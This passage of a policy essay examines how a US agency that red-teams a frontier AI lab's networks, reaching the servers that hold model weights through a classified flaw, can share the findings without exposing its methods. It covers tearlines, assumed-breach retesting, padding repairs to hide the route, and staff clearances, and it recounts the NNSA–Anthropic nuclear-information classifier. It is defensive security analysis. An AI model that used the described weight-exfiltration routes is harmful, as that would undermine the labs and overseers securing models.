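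An engineer could respond by starting a review, which might take weeks and might not find the faulty rule. The sentence would give the engineer no reason to put that review ahead of the many others a large company has planned, and no particular result to check. A foreign service would learn almost nothing from it, though an officer who knew of the service's plans might wonder why the Americans had picked that subject.

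Only the working tearline is both useful and reasonably safe. This middle version is possible only because the finding rested on a fault in the lab's own settings as well as the login flaw.

The agency can easily test a draft by giving it, with the lab's network diagrams, to one of its own engineers who has not read the report. It can then ask the engineer where the fault is, how soon it needs fixing, and how to tell that the repair has worked. Someone who has read the report is a poor judge of this because they will unknowingly fill gaps in the draft from memory. The lab's cleared representative, who has read the report, is better placed to check that the tearline agrees with it.

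### How useful existing warnings are

No public study covers tearlines written from red-team findings. The nearest evidence concerns the warnings agencies send to banks, power companies and one another about attackers.

The most favourable evidence comes from Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviewed all 118 notices that one Treasury office shared with the financial sector and other partners in 2023 and 2024. That office rewrites intelligence, mostly from the department's own analysts, in unclassified form. The auditors judged the notices timely and adequate, and none contained classified information.

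However, the auditors interviewed Treasury officials and listed no interviews with banks. They also used the 2015 Act's definition of timely, which includes sharing "as quickly as operationally practical". By that standard, a notice that spends six weeks in a declassification review can still count as timely. In the one case where the audit gives both dates, the office received an unclassified warning on 30 December 2024 and sent the resulting notice to financial firms on 3 January. Four days is respectable over a holiday, but the warning did not need a declassification review.

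The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies jointly reviewed the same two years and concluded that sharing had improved and was generally timely. Their findings, published in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), are based on interviews with officials and, where the inspectors thought it necessary, checks of sample items.

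The officials they interviewed also described serious problems. Treasury officials complained that information from other agencies was usually classified, which made it much less useful, and that it often arrived without any context once declassified. Treasury's security operations centre received some warnings weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Defense Department officials sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on. Both are federal agencies with cleared staff and secure networks, so an uncleared company is unlikely to get better service.

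The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, questioned some of the recipients for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). It put open-ended questions to 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, mostly industry councils and information-sharing centres, and counted the obstacles each one raised.

| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) |
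|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Information too thin to act on | 5 | 4 |

Members of one industry council told the investigators that the warnings could be vague. They wanted specific technical signs of an attack and advice on how to use them. Another council pointed to an FBI notice from March 2022 about attacks on election officials in October 2021. The sample was small, with seven outside bodies and no individual companies, but the investigators asked open-ended questions and so did not prompt these answers.

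The complaint is also old. In a GAO survey covered by Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010), only 27 per cent of 56 industry representatives thought the government was giving them timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that agencies had met the 2015 Act's requirements but that several long-standing barriers to sharing remained. Both can be true because the requirements GAO looked at were to develop procedures for sharing and remove personal information, while companies care whether they can use the information they receive.

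Sharing more unclassified information has not solved the problem of missing context. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, runs an automated feed of unclassified threat indicators. Sharing through the feed fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop, partly because a federal partner withdrew over unspecified security concerns. It then recovered. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC OIG) reports that the Department of Homeland Security received about 1 million items through the feed in 2023 and 10 million in 2024. But Commerce Department officials found that many items lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant, and Energy Department officials said companies were fatigued by the volume.

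A tearline that reaches a lab two months late is still useful, because the opening in the lab's network will still be there. But anyone else who found the opening in the meantime could have copied the weights. A bank that receives an attacker's internet address two months late, by contrast, may get nothing of value, because the attacker has moved on.

### The companies' complaint and the agencies' caution

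Companies often suspect that agencies withhold information out of habit. The National Council of ISACs (2024), which represents the centres where companies in each industry share threat information, blames a culture in which officials feel they must keep sensitive intelligence for law enforcement investigations.

Some people inside government agree that secrecy is excessive. In *Unveiling Public Safety*, a paper from the intelligence agencies' university, Pfaff and Ripley (2024) describe officers who classify material "just to be on the safe side", including emails inviting a colleague to lunch. They cite estimates that over-classification costs $18 billion a year and that 400 million pages are waiting for declassification review. The $18 billion figure is probably too high, since it is close to the official estimate of what the entire classification system cost in 2017, including justified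 secrecy.

CISA used classified indicators to protect federal networks and, through approved internet companies, private ones, but closed both services in December 2023. Officials told the inspectors general that the successes did not justify the cost in technology and staff. GAO found that the service for private customers had attracted only about 15 participants by October 2022.

An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that government has no competitive advantage in distributing unclassified indicators, because companies can get them from public sources or buy them. That argument doesn't apply to a red-team finding. No vendor sells an account of how a government team reached a particular lab's model weights, so even a heavily edited version could be more useful to the lab than thousands of ordinary indicators.

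Agencies are cautious because readers may work out more from a release than it states. Pfaff and Ripley quote former intelligence officials who warned that adversaries can sometimes "work backward" from a release to its source, then arrest the source or feed them false information. In 1927, for example, British ministers justified breaking off relations with the Soviet Union by reading decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament. Moscow changed its ciphers, and British codebreakers could no longer read its most important diplomatic messages.

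But the ministers had released the telegrams almost word for word, which a tearline is meant to avoid. Pfaff and Ripley recommend releasing the main judgments without the raw reporting. As an example, they cite US agencies, which protected their sources while publishing detailed warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The danger to sources and tools is a good reason to leave the program and the foreign service out of the lab's tearline, but a much weaker reason to delay it. Intelligence about an attack may arrive without notice, but an agency that has agreed to test a lab knows months ahead that it will need an unclassified report. It can settle most of the wording before testing begins.

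### Lost confidence levels and combined releases

Writers who shorten a report are tempted to cut its qualifications first. For example, if "we have moderate confidence that attackers will try this route" becomes "attackers will try this route", the lab may shut down its weight servers for a week because of one uncertain source. If nothing then happens, its managers may ignore the next warning. Pfaff and Ripley advise agencies to keep critical caveats in what they release, and also to favour high-confidence judgments. Favouring high-confidence judgments would remove this warning altogether, because it has only moderate confidence.

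The tearline should separate what the testers did from what the agency believes. The testers certainly reached the controllers, and only the threat is in doubt. Directive 209 provides two labels, "potentially credible" and "undetermined", for the source of a threat report that nobody has evaluated yet. It also requires agencies to tell recipients promptly if their assessment of a source changes. The lab should ask for the same updates, since an engineer who has postponed other work because of a warning needs to know if the source turns out to have lied.

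A tearline that is safe alone may reveal a secret when read with another. Suppose 60 people in the foreign service know that it plans to use remote-management controllers and 25 know that it plans to act before July, but only four know both. The agency sends one lab a tearline that mentions the controllers and another lab a tearline that mentions July. The first leaves the foreign service with 60 suspects and the second with 25. If the service obtains both and guesses that they came from the same source, it can narrow the suspects to the four people who knew both facts.

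Different versions of the same report create a similar risk. If the agency sends the working tearline to the lab and a fuller one to a trusted defence contractor, a spy who obtains both can see which words the agency thought too sensitive for the lab.

To guard against this, one office in the agency could keep a list of everything released on a subject, compare each new draft with it, and send all recipients identical wording where possible. The comparison takes time, which is another reason to do most of the drafting before the test. The list also can't cover what others publish. If the controllers' manufacturer announces an urgent update a week after the lab receives its tearline, a foreign service with both documents may guess that the testers had a way past the login.

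## Conveying a weakness without the method that exposed it

The working tearline was possible only because the lab had made a mistake that the agency could describe without mentioning its secret. Suppose instead that the lab's settings were correct. The testers started, by agreement, from an administrator's machine, and only the secret program got them past the controllers' login. Any sentence that tells the engineers where to look then points to the flaw, however carefully the agency words it. The agency can still protect the lab, but only in ways that don't describe the weakness.

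### Reporting only the outcome and the fixes

The simplest way is to tell the lab what the testers achieved and what to change, and to leave out everything in between:

> Testers reached the servers that hold your model weights and could have copied them. Within 14 days, update all software on those servers to the current version, require a separate login for every administrative connection, and cap how much data the servers can send out each day. We will then test again.

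The update installs the January version of the controllers' software, which closes the flaw, but it also updates everything else on the servers. The separate login would stop an intruder who had another way past the first login. The cap works whatever route the intruder takes. If the weights fill a terabyte and the servers may send out ten gigabytes a day, copying them takes 100 days, which gives the lab a fair chance of noticing.

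A defence can be public for years without revealing the attack it defeats. In the early 1970s an IBM team designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 the team knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the team designed the cipher's substitution tables to defeat this attack, then had to keep the attack secret for 18 years for national security reasons. The tables were public and protected everyone who used the cipher, but outside researchers did not publish the attack until around 1990.

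Because the tables were unexplained, many people suspected that they hid a trap door for the NSA, which had discussed the design with IBM. They were wrong about the tables, but the suspicion was reasonable. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. A lab that receives a list of unexplained changes from the NSA will want to be sure that none of them gives the NSA access to its systems. It should have little trouble accepting a manufacturer's update or an extra login, but it would have good reason to refuse a sealed government device next to the servers that hold its model weights.

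The engineers also can't check their own work, because they don't know what they are fixing. If the new login breaks an automatic repair tool, an engineer might exempt that tool, which might leave the controllers open. Only the testers can find out whether it did, by attacking again with the secret program.

Too many retests would reveal the route the testers used, though. If there are 16 ways into the servers, a curious engineer could close eight of them, ask for a retest, and learn from the result whether that route was among the eight. Halving the remaining candidates each time would identify it in four rounds. The agency should therefore retest only after the lab has finished the whole list, and agree beforehand how many retests it will do.

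### Repeating the attack with public techniques

The lab could hire a second team, whose members have never seen the classified report, to try to reach the weights using only tools and techniques that anyone can obtain. This team would have no classified information to repeat, so its account should be unclassified. The account would belong to the lab, and all twelve engineers could read it.

The agency must be careful what it tells the second team. Telling it to look at the controllers would draw on the classified report, so that instruction might itself be classified. Telling it to copy the dummy file, starting from an administrator's machine, would reveal nothing, because both sides agreed on that goal and starting point before the first test.

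The second team cannot get past the controllers' login with public techniques, since only the agency knows of the flaw. But the lab can give the team a working password and ask how far it gets from there, which security firms call an assumed-breach test. The test would show that the login is the only barrier between an intruder and the weights, which is most of what the engineers need to know. To avoid singling out the controllers, the lab should give the team passwords to several systems in turn.

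Since 2014, Britain's financial regulators have used private teams to imitate state attackers under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that a bank hires two accredited companies. One studies who might attack the bank and writes realistic scenarios, and the other carries them out, usually against the bank's live systems. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test while it is under way.

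The scenarios combine evidence about real attackers with open-source information about the bank. Private companies write them, so the bank's engineers don't need a clearance to see how the testers got in. The tested bank holds more detail than the government does, because the Bank of England tells banks to remove technical details such as system names and configurations from the reports before sending them to the regulator.

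CBEST also has a version of the borrowed password. If the company writing the scenarios finds a serious weakness, it must tell the bank at once, and the bank may fix it straight away. The testers can then simulate the weakness so that the repair does not cut the test short.

These methods find many weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. Highly capable state attackers were among those the testers imitated most often, yet the weaknesses were mostly basic: poor passwords, unpatched systems, and too little separation between networks, including between development systems and live ones. The regulators did not publish how many tactics failed, so the success rate can't be calculated. Still, the results suggest that a team without secret tools can often get far into a well-funded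 company's systems.

A lab should not conclude that such a team can stand in for a spy agency. The Bank of England concedes that real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore the legal and ethical limits on its testers. It also notes that knowledge of a company's internal networks is usually the hardest to gain lawfully, so banks give their testers some of it.

A second team may also reach the weights by a different route from the first. That would prove that the weights can be reached and give managers an unclassified reason to spend money, but the engineers might close only the route the second team found. The cleared representative who has read the full report can check whether the two routes match. If they don't, the lab still needs the agency's list of fixes.

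The other drawback is that a CBEST assessment takes nine to twelve months on average, including about ten weeks for the scenarios and fourteen for the attack. No lab should leave a path to its weights open for that long. It would be better to run the public-technique test before the classified one. Whatever it finds will be unclassified from the start, and the agency can save its secret tools for the weaknesses that remain.

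### Having a cleared company apply the defence

The government can also give its secret to a trusted third party, which uses it to protect the company without explaining how. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a now-closed service for private networks, worked this way. The government passed secret indicators, such as the internet addresses that attackers used, to a few accredited internet providers, which used them to protect their customers' networks (CISA, 2021). One of the services blocked connections to listed domain names, so a customer's employee who clicked on a link to one would fail to reach the site. Nobody at the customer's company needed a clearance.

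The idea came from a 2011 Pentagon trial with about 20 defence contractors. About halfway through the planned 90 days, William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the trial had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and given the government hundreds of new signatures, the digital fingerprints of malicious code (Department of Defense, *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*, 2011).

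A later evaluation, which the Pentagon commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University, was much less favourable. The Pentagon did not publish it, but the Washington Post obtained the findings. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) reports that only two of the 52 incidents of malicious activity detected during the trial were found using NSA data. The contractors could have found the rest without the NSA's help. Lynn's hundreds and the evaluation's 52 are probably counts of different things, since a single campaign can produce many blocked emails, but only the evaluation measures what the secret data added.

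Part of the trouble was that the NSA's signatures were at first "stale when deployed", according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, which summarised the Post's story. But the evaluation found that internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that the government did not need to monitor private networks directly. Companies with weaker defences stood to gain the most.

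The permanent programme grew slowly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) reports that 40 organisations were taking part by May 2014. But only two providers were operating, and their customers came from three of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Vetting a new provider could take eight months. Government analysts reviewed the indicators by hand and sent out 50 to 60 of them three times a week. One provider complained that most of the indicators were unclassified and available elsewhere.

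This record is less discouraging for red-team findings than it looks, because a secret flaw is new to the lab and even a late warning is useful. The time vetting takes is a more serious objection, because an agency can hardly spend eight months clearing a provider to deal with one finding.

An internet provider would also be in the wrong place, because the testers in the invented case moved between machines inside the lab, and a filter on the lab's internet connection would not have detected them. A cloud company would be better placed if the lab rents its weight servers from one. Some large cloud companies run classified systems for the government and so already have cleared staff. Those staff could read the finding and update the controllers on their own company's machines, and the lab might notice only a short maintenance window. If the lab owns its servers, the manufacturer might do the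 same, but only if the agency is willing to give up its tool.

### Sending the lab's data to cleared analysts

The electricity industry's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, or CRISP, works in the opposite direction. Power companies install devices that collect data about the traffic on their networks. Analysts with access to the Energy Department's national laboratories examine the data, partly using government intelligence. If they see signs of an intruder, they warn the company, and they can do so without revealing any secrets.

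Companies pay a fee to take part in CRISP, so the fact that it has lasted is some evidence that they value it. According to the *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) from the E-ISAC, the industry body that runs CRISP with the department, it is now also open to oil and natural gas companies. Ball (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Ball*, told a House subcommittee that participating companies serve more than 90 per cent of US electricity customers. He also said that CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA publicly exposed the group.

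Those seven months are the best public example of this kind of help, but the account comes from Ball, who runs the industry body and was asking Congress to support CRISP's funding. He did not say how many companies acted on the early reports, or whether the analysts could have spotted the group without classified information.

For a lab, this approach would allow a search of old records for earlier intrusions, which the working tearline left out. The lab could send a year of records from its weight servers to cleared analysts, who would search them and report either that they had found nothing or that the lab should examine a particular machine. A report that they had found nothing would reveal very little. If they named a machine, the engineers would learn roughly where the flaw is, but by then an intruder probably knows about it too, so the agency has less to protect.

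The lab would have to accept that government analysts could learn a good deal about how it works. Records of traffic between servers can show how many machines a lab uses for training and when it starts a large run. CRISP participants keep ownership of their data, and a lab should insist on the same and negotiate limits on the data's use and retention before the test.

### Letting the lab build the test and the government mark it

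The one detailed public example involving a frontier lab concerns what a model tells its users about nuclear weapons, not the security of the lab's network. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

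After a year of testing, the two sides wanted a classifier, a program that would sort harmful conversations about nuclear technology from innocent ones. The NNSA could not tell the company everything that made a question dangerous, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They got round this in stages:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.
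2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic used the corrections to improve it before repeating the cycle.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so perhaps 80 were innocent. With a sample that small, a classifier that wrongly flagged three per cent of innocent conversations could still have raised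 no false alarms by luck.

The classifier did raise false alarms once it was running on real conversations. It flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second program, which looks at several flagged conversations together, to clear them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing it was in use.

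A network test could work the same way. The lab would build several copies of its weight servers without the real weights, apply a different repair to each, and send them to the agency. The agency would attack the copies in its own building with the secret program and return only a pass or fail for each. Nobody at the lab would see the program run, and it would leave no records on the lab's machines.

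But the marks can reveal the flaw, just as repeated retests can. If two versions differ only in the controllers' software and one fails, the engineers will know where the flaw is. The NNSA could safely correct hundreds of labels because it had already decided the lab could have the underlying list. An agency keeping a single flaw secret should mark only a few versions, each with many changes. A copy also never exactly matches the original, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failed attack on the real servers.

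### What the fixes themselves reveal

All these methods eventually lead to changes in the lab's systems, and an observer who sees the changes may infer the red team's route. Adding unnecessary fixes makes this harder. A simple calculation shows how much protection these extra fixes provide and how much burden they add.

Suppose there are 16 possible routes to the weights, all equally likely to the observer, and each takes the same work to close. Information theorists measure what the observer learns in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. An observer who narrows the 16 routes to *n* has learned log₂(16/*n*) bits.

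| Routes the lab closes | Observer's chance of guessing the route | Information revealed | Work compared with closing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | the same |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 bit | 2 times |
| 12 | 1 in 12 | about 0.4 bits | 3 times |
| 16 | 1 in 16 | none | 4 times |

A report that points to four routes therefore reveals 2 bits, while a package of fixes for 12 reveals about 0.4 but takes three times the work. The benefit shrinks as more routes are added. Going from four to eight saves 1 bit, but going from 12 to 16 takes the same extra work and saves only 0.4, so eight may often be the sensible compromise.

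Real routes are not equally likely. Suppose outsiders already think there is a 50 per cent chance that the testers used one notorious route, and that the other 15 share the remaining 50 per cent equally. If the lab closes four routes including the notorious one, outsiders' confidence that the testers used it rises to 83 per cent. If the lab closes 12 including that route, their confidence rises to only 58 per cent. But if the package of 12 leaves the notorious route out, outsiders can rule it out, and the package reveals about 1.3 bits, three times as much as before. The agency should therefore include the routes that outsiders most suspect, whether or not the testers used them.

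The calculation also assumes that the observer sees only the finished package. A spy inside the lab would see the order of the work. If the engineers close the dangerous route and three others in the first week and leave the other eight until the summer, the spy can concentrate on the first four, and the other eight do almost nothing to hide the dangerous one. Working in random order solves this but leaves the dangerous route open for longer. If the engineers close one route a week, it would close after six and a half weeks on average in a package of 12, compared with two and a half in a package of four. For model weights, the added concealment isn't worth the delay unless the lab can temporarily block all 12 routes on the first day.

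Reusing a program also creates a risk. If the agency uses the same program against five labs and sends each a package containing the true route and 11 others chosen at random, someone who obtained all five packages would find only about four routes common to all of them. That is no better than sending one short list. Sending every lab the same 12 routes avoids this.

Broad hardening is worthwhile when the lab would have had to do most of the work anyway. The Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, and its testers keep getting in through basic faults. If the lab already plans to make nine of the 12 fixes, keeping the method secret adds only three unnecessary fixes and some rescheduling. Broad hardening is also easier to justify when the agency depends on the tool against important foreign targets.

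The agency has an incentive to ask for too much, because it benefits from the secrecy while the lab pays for the extra work. The agreement should require the agency to contribute money or engineers for any fix it requests mainly as cover. This should be possible, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists technical support among the things agencies may offer labs. An agency that has to contribute to these fixes may well decide that some of its tools are not worth protecting, and tell the lab which login is broken.

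## Clearing individual members of the company's staff

If an agency is willing to tell the lab which login is broken but not to declassify the flaw, somebody at the lab needs a clearance. In the invented case, seven of the twelve engineers could in principle hold one at the right level: the two who already have clearances and the five other US citizens. Clearing them to that level would be cheap but slow, and the lab can't start the process itself.

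### How a person gets a clearance

A federal agency, or a contractor working for one, must sponsor each clearance and state why the person needs access. Executive Order 12968 (1995) restricts clearances to people with a demonstrated need and requires agencies to keep the number to a minimum, so a company can't apply just because it wants cleared staff. It also can't pay for an investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, bills other federal agencies for them.

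The sponsored person gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Mistakes at this stage cause delays. In the spring of 2026, investigators rejected 2.9 per cent of submissions, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to sort out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

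For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. While the investigation continues, the agency may grant interim access based on the early checks, which is the best option for a lab that needs access quickly. But the agency can refuse, the applicant can't appeal that refusal, and interim access usually excludes the most sensitive compartments.

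Interim access is easily confused with a "preliminary determination", which lets a person start a job before vetting ends but does not by itself permit access to classified information. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers being vetted can start work before the final decision.

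Officials called adjudicators then weigh the results against 13 published guidelines and decide whether to grant the clearance. The guidelines on foreign influence and drug use are likely to matter most at an AI company. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside experts into government during a crisis, LawAI warns that the drug rules may disqualify or discourage talented people, especially in Silicon Valley. Past drug use does not automatically disqualify anyone, but an engineer who expects awkward questions may decide not to apply.

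A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement. From that point the government continuously checks their criminal, financial and other records. This "continuous vetting" has largely replaced reinvestigations every few years, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

### Sponsors for a company without classified contracts

Most cleared people in the private sector work on classified contracts for companies that hold a facility clearance. A lab with such contracts may also be able to get what contractors call overhead clearances for security staff who support the work generally. Agencies handle these inconsistently. Industry members told NISPPAC (2024), the committee where contractors and officials discuss security rules, that some agencies would not let a company replace a cleared employee who left.

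For a lab with no classified contracts, the main route is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme that began in 2006. It sponsors clearances for people who protect critical infrastructure and have no federal employer or contract. The programme now operates under *Executive Order 13549* (White House, 2010), which set rules for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private bodies. Inside Defense reported that the order caps access at Secret unless the sponsoring agency finds, case by case, a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for more. *Executive Order 13636* (White House, 2013) directed DHS to process these clearances faster.

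DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) sets out the steps. A federal official nominates the person on a short form that gives their job and the reason they need access. A senior official approves or rejects the nomination. The department collects the person's Social Security number and opens the full questionnaire only after the nomination is approved. After the investigation, the department's security office emails its decision.

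The lab would have difficulty finding a nominator and then showing that its engineers qualify. Under CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a nominee needs either a seat on one of the councils that represent infrastructure industries, or infrastructure-protection duties and a need to know. The 2024 presidential memorandum that lists the 16 critical infrastructure sectors does not include AI, so a lab would probably have to present itself as part of the information technology sector. The programme is also small. CISA expected about 550 requests a year from all sectors, down from an earlier estimate of 660.

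The clearance programme is also in poor shape. In January 2026 Richard Dejausserand, the DHS official responsible for its policy, described a "significant disconnect" between departments over how to process these clearances. Treasury was asking DHS to pay for some of them without an agreement, according to the SLTPS-PAC's *Transcript* (2026), the record of the programme's advisory committee. He planned a thorough review of the 2010 order. By July he was calling the clearance process "a hot mess". The SLTPS-PAC's *Meeting Transcript* (2026) records that nine of the committee's eleven seats for members from outside the federal government were vacant and that CISA had no member. Dejausserand, who had worked in the field for about 14 years, could not recall the committee establishing any policy.

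He spoke openly about this because he wants to fix it, and his office was going through a major reorganisation. But the SLTPS-PAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) postponed the clearance process to a later phase of the work, after recruiting members and building a web page. CISA cannot clear its own recruits quickly either. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after the previous year's cuts.

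A lab would do better to ask the agency that wants to test it for help getting staff cleared. The June 2026 memorandum already allows help with vetting, and an agency that has agreed to break into a company's servers can easily explain why someone at the company needs to know the result.

### Times and prices for the twelve engineers

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, published DCSA's latest average times for defence contractors. DCSA (2025) set the prices below, which apply from October 2026 and were awaiting final approval when it announced them. They are for agencies outside the Defense Department, such as DHS, and cover only the investigation.

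| Level | Getting started | Investigation | Decision | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days | $455 |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days | $5,890 |

For both Secret and Top Secret clearances, the decision takes longer than the investigation, so paying for a faster investigation helps only a little. DCSA offers a priority service for Top Secret investigations, at $6,361, but not for Secret ones. Investigative work abroad adds $990, a charge that will be common for AI engineers, many of whom have studied or lived overseas. Continuous vetting costs $6.95 a month per person.

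These averages now include every case, but DCSA's older figures often left out the slowest tenth, so comparing them can't establish whether the wait has grown. The averages are only a rough guide to the DHS route, because DHS makes its own decisions. Dejausserand mentioned a Texas police lieutenant on a child exploitation task force whose clearance had been pending for eight months.

Suppose that the two cleared engineers in the invented case hold Secret clearances, and that a sponsor nominates people on 9 March, the day the testers reached the controllers.

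| Engineers | Level sought | Average date of decision | Cost of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with Secret clearances | Top Secret | 7 November | $11,780 |
| Five other US citizens | Secret | 22 September | $2,275 |
| The same five | Top Secret | 7 November | $29,450 |
| Five non-citizens | Not eligible for an ordinary clearance | None | None |

Clearing all seven citizens to Top Secret would cost the government $41,230, which is trivial compared with the value of the model weights, but the timing is a problem. According to the classified report, the foreign service planned to break in before July. The sponsor would have had to start in early July of the previous year to have the seven cleared by 9 March.

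Averages also flatter the position of a lab that needs several people. Across the whole government, investigations in the category that includes Top Secret took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, but only 67 for the fastest 90 per cent. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone. If each of seven engineers has a one in ten chance of being a slow case, the chance that at least one of them is slow is 52 per cent. (The government-wide averages are a poor guide to contractors' own waits because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains, but they are the only ones published both ways.)

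The clearance level matters less if the agency has classified each part of the finding properly. Under the classification guide suggested earlier for this test, the unknown flaw in the controllers' login is Secret, and only the program and the intelligence about the foreign service are Top Secret. The two engineers who hold Secret clearances could then learn about the flaw on the first day, without new clearances, if the agency accepts that they need to know and describes it in a separate document.

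### The five engineers who are not citizens

The government can give a non-citizen a limited access authorisation, which permits the person to see particular classified information but is not a clearance. The contractor rules reserve it for rare cases in which the person has an unusual skill that is urgently needed for a specific government contract and no suitable US citizen is readily available. It covers information classified no higher than Secret, and only information that the government could release to the person's own country. The 1995 order also requires that investigators be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life.

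It would be nearly useless here. It excludes all intelligence information, and the test may not count as a government contract. An agency would be very unlikely to agree that a secret flaw in widely sold controllers is releasable to India or China, for example. Even for a British or Australian engineer, the agency would have to decide that it was willing to tell the engineer's government. Becoming a citizen takes too long to help with any one finding, since most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply.

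The lab should plan on these five never reading the classified version, though they can still do much of the repair from the working tearline. If one of them understands the controllers best, the agency has a strong reason to include more information in the tearline, because vetting cannot give that engineer access to the rest.

LawAI points out that citizenship rules exclude a significant share of the AI experts working in America. A lab can't easily solve this by hiring only citizens for its security team. US law restricts such preferences unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires them, and the lab would be turning away good engineers so that its team could read a report it may receive once a year.

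### Former intelligence officers

AI labs have been recruiting people who once had extensive access. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. General Nakasone, the former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

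A past job at an intelligence agency does not show that a staff member can read a classified report today. People lose access when they leave an agency, because they no longer have the job that gave them a need to know. They may keep their eligibility, which is the government's finding that they are trustworthy enough to have access. The Defense Department's count of eligible people includes some who have left but are still in the system. Some former officials keep or regain access by advising an agency, but the lab has to ask, because a career history won't show whether they have it.

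For roughly two years after an officer leaves a cleared job, a new sponsor can usually use their existing eligibility to restore access without a full investigation. Within the Defense Department, moving someone already vetted to a new organisation takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A lab that needs a cleared person at short notice should therefore look first for staff who recently left cleared jobs and ask the testing agency to sponsor one of them.

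A former intelligence officer who no longer has access to classified information still knows what an agency can reasonably release and whom to ask, which could help a good deal in negotiating a tearline. But the officer remains bound by old secrecy agreements, and may recognise the technique behind a vague warning without being allowed to tell the lab's engineers. A lab should not press former officers to guess what such a warning refers to.

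### The burdens on the engineer and the lab

The standard nondisclosure agreement binds a person for life unless the government releases them in writing, so an engineer who reads a single finding is still bound after leaving the lab. The separate agreement for compartmented intelligence also requires the signer to submit any writing that contains or might be based on that intelligence for government review before showing it to anyone without clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

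Engineers at AI labs publish papers, speak at conferences and write blog posts about their work, and they may well write about remote management again. Someone who has read only the Secret passage on the login has less to submit for prepublication review than someone admitted to the compartment. That is another reason to give most people the lower level, and to give compartmented access only to people who don't mind publishing more slowly.

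Changing jobs also becomes harder. A clearance depends on a sponsor with a continuing need, so an engineer who moves to another lab may lose access. The lab the engineer leaves also loses the access it had through them. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a move to a new classified programme, and contractors complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

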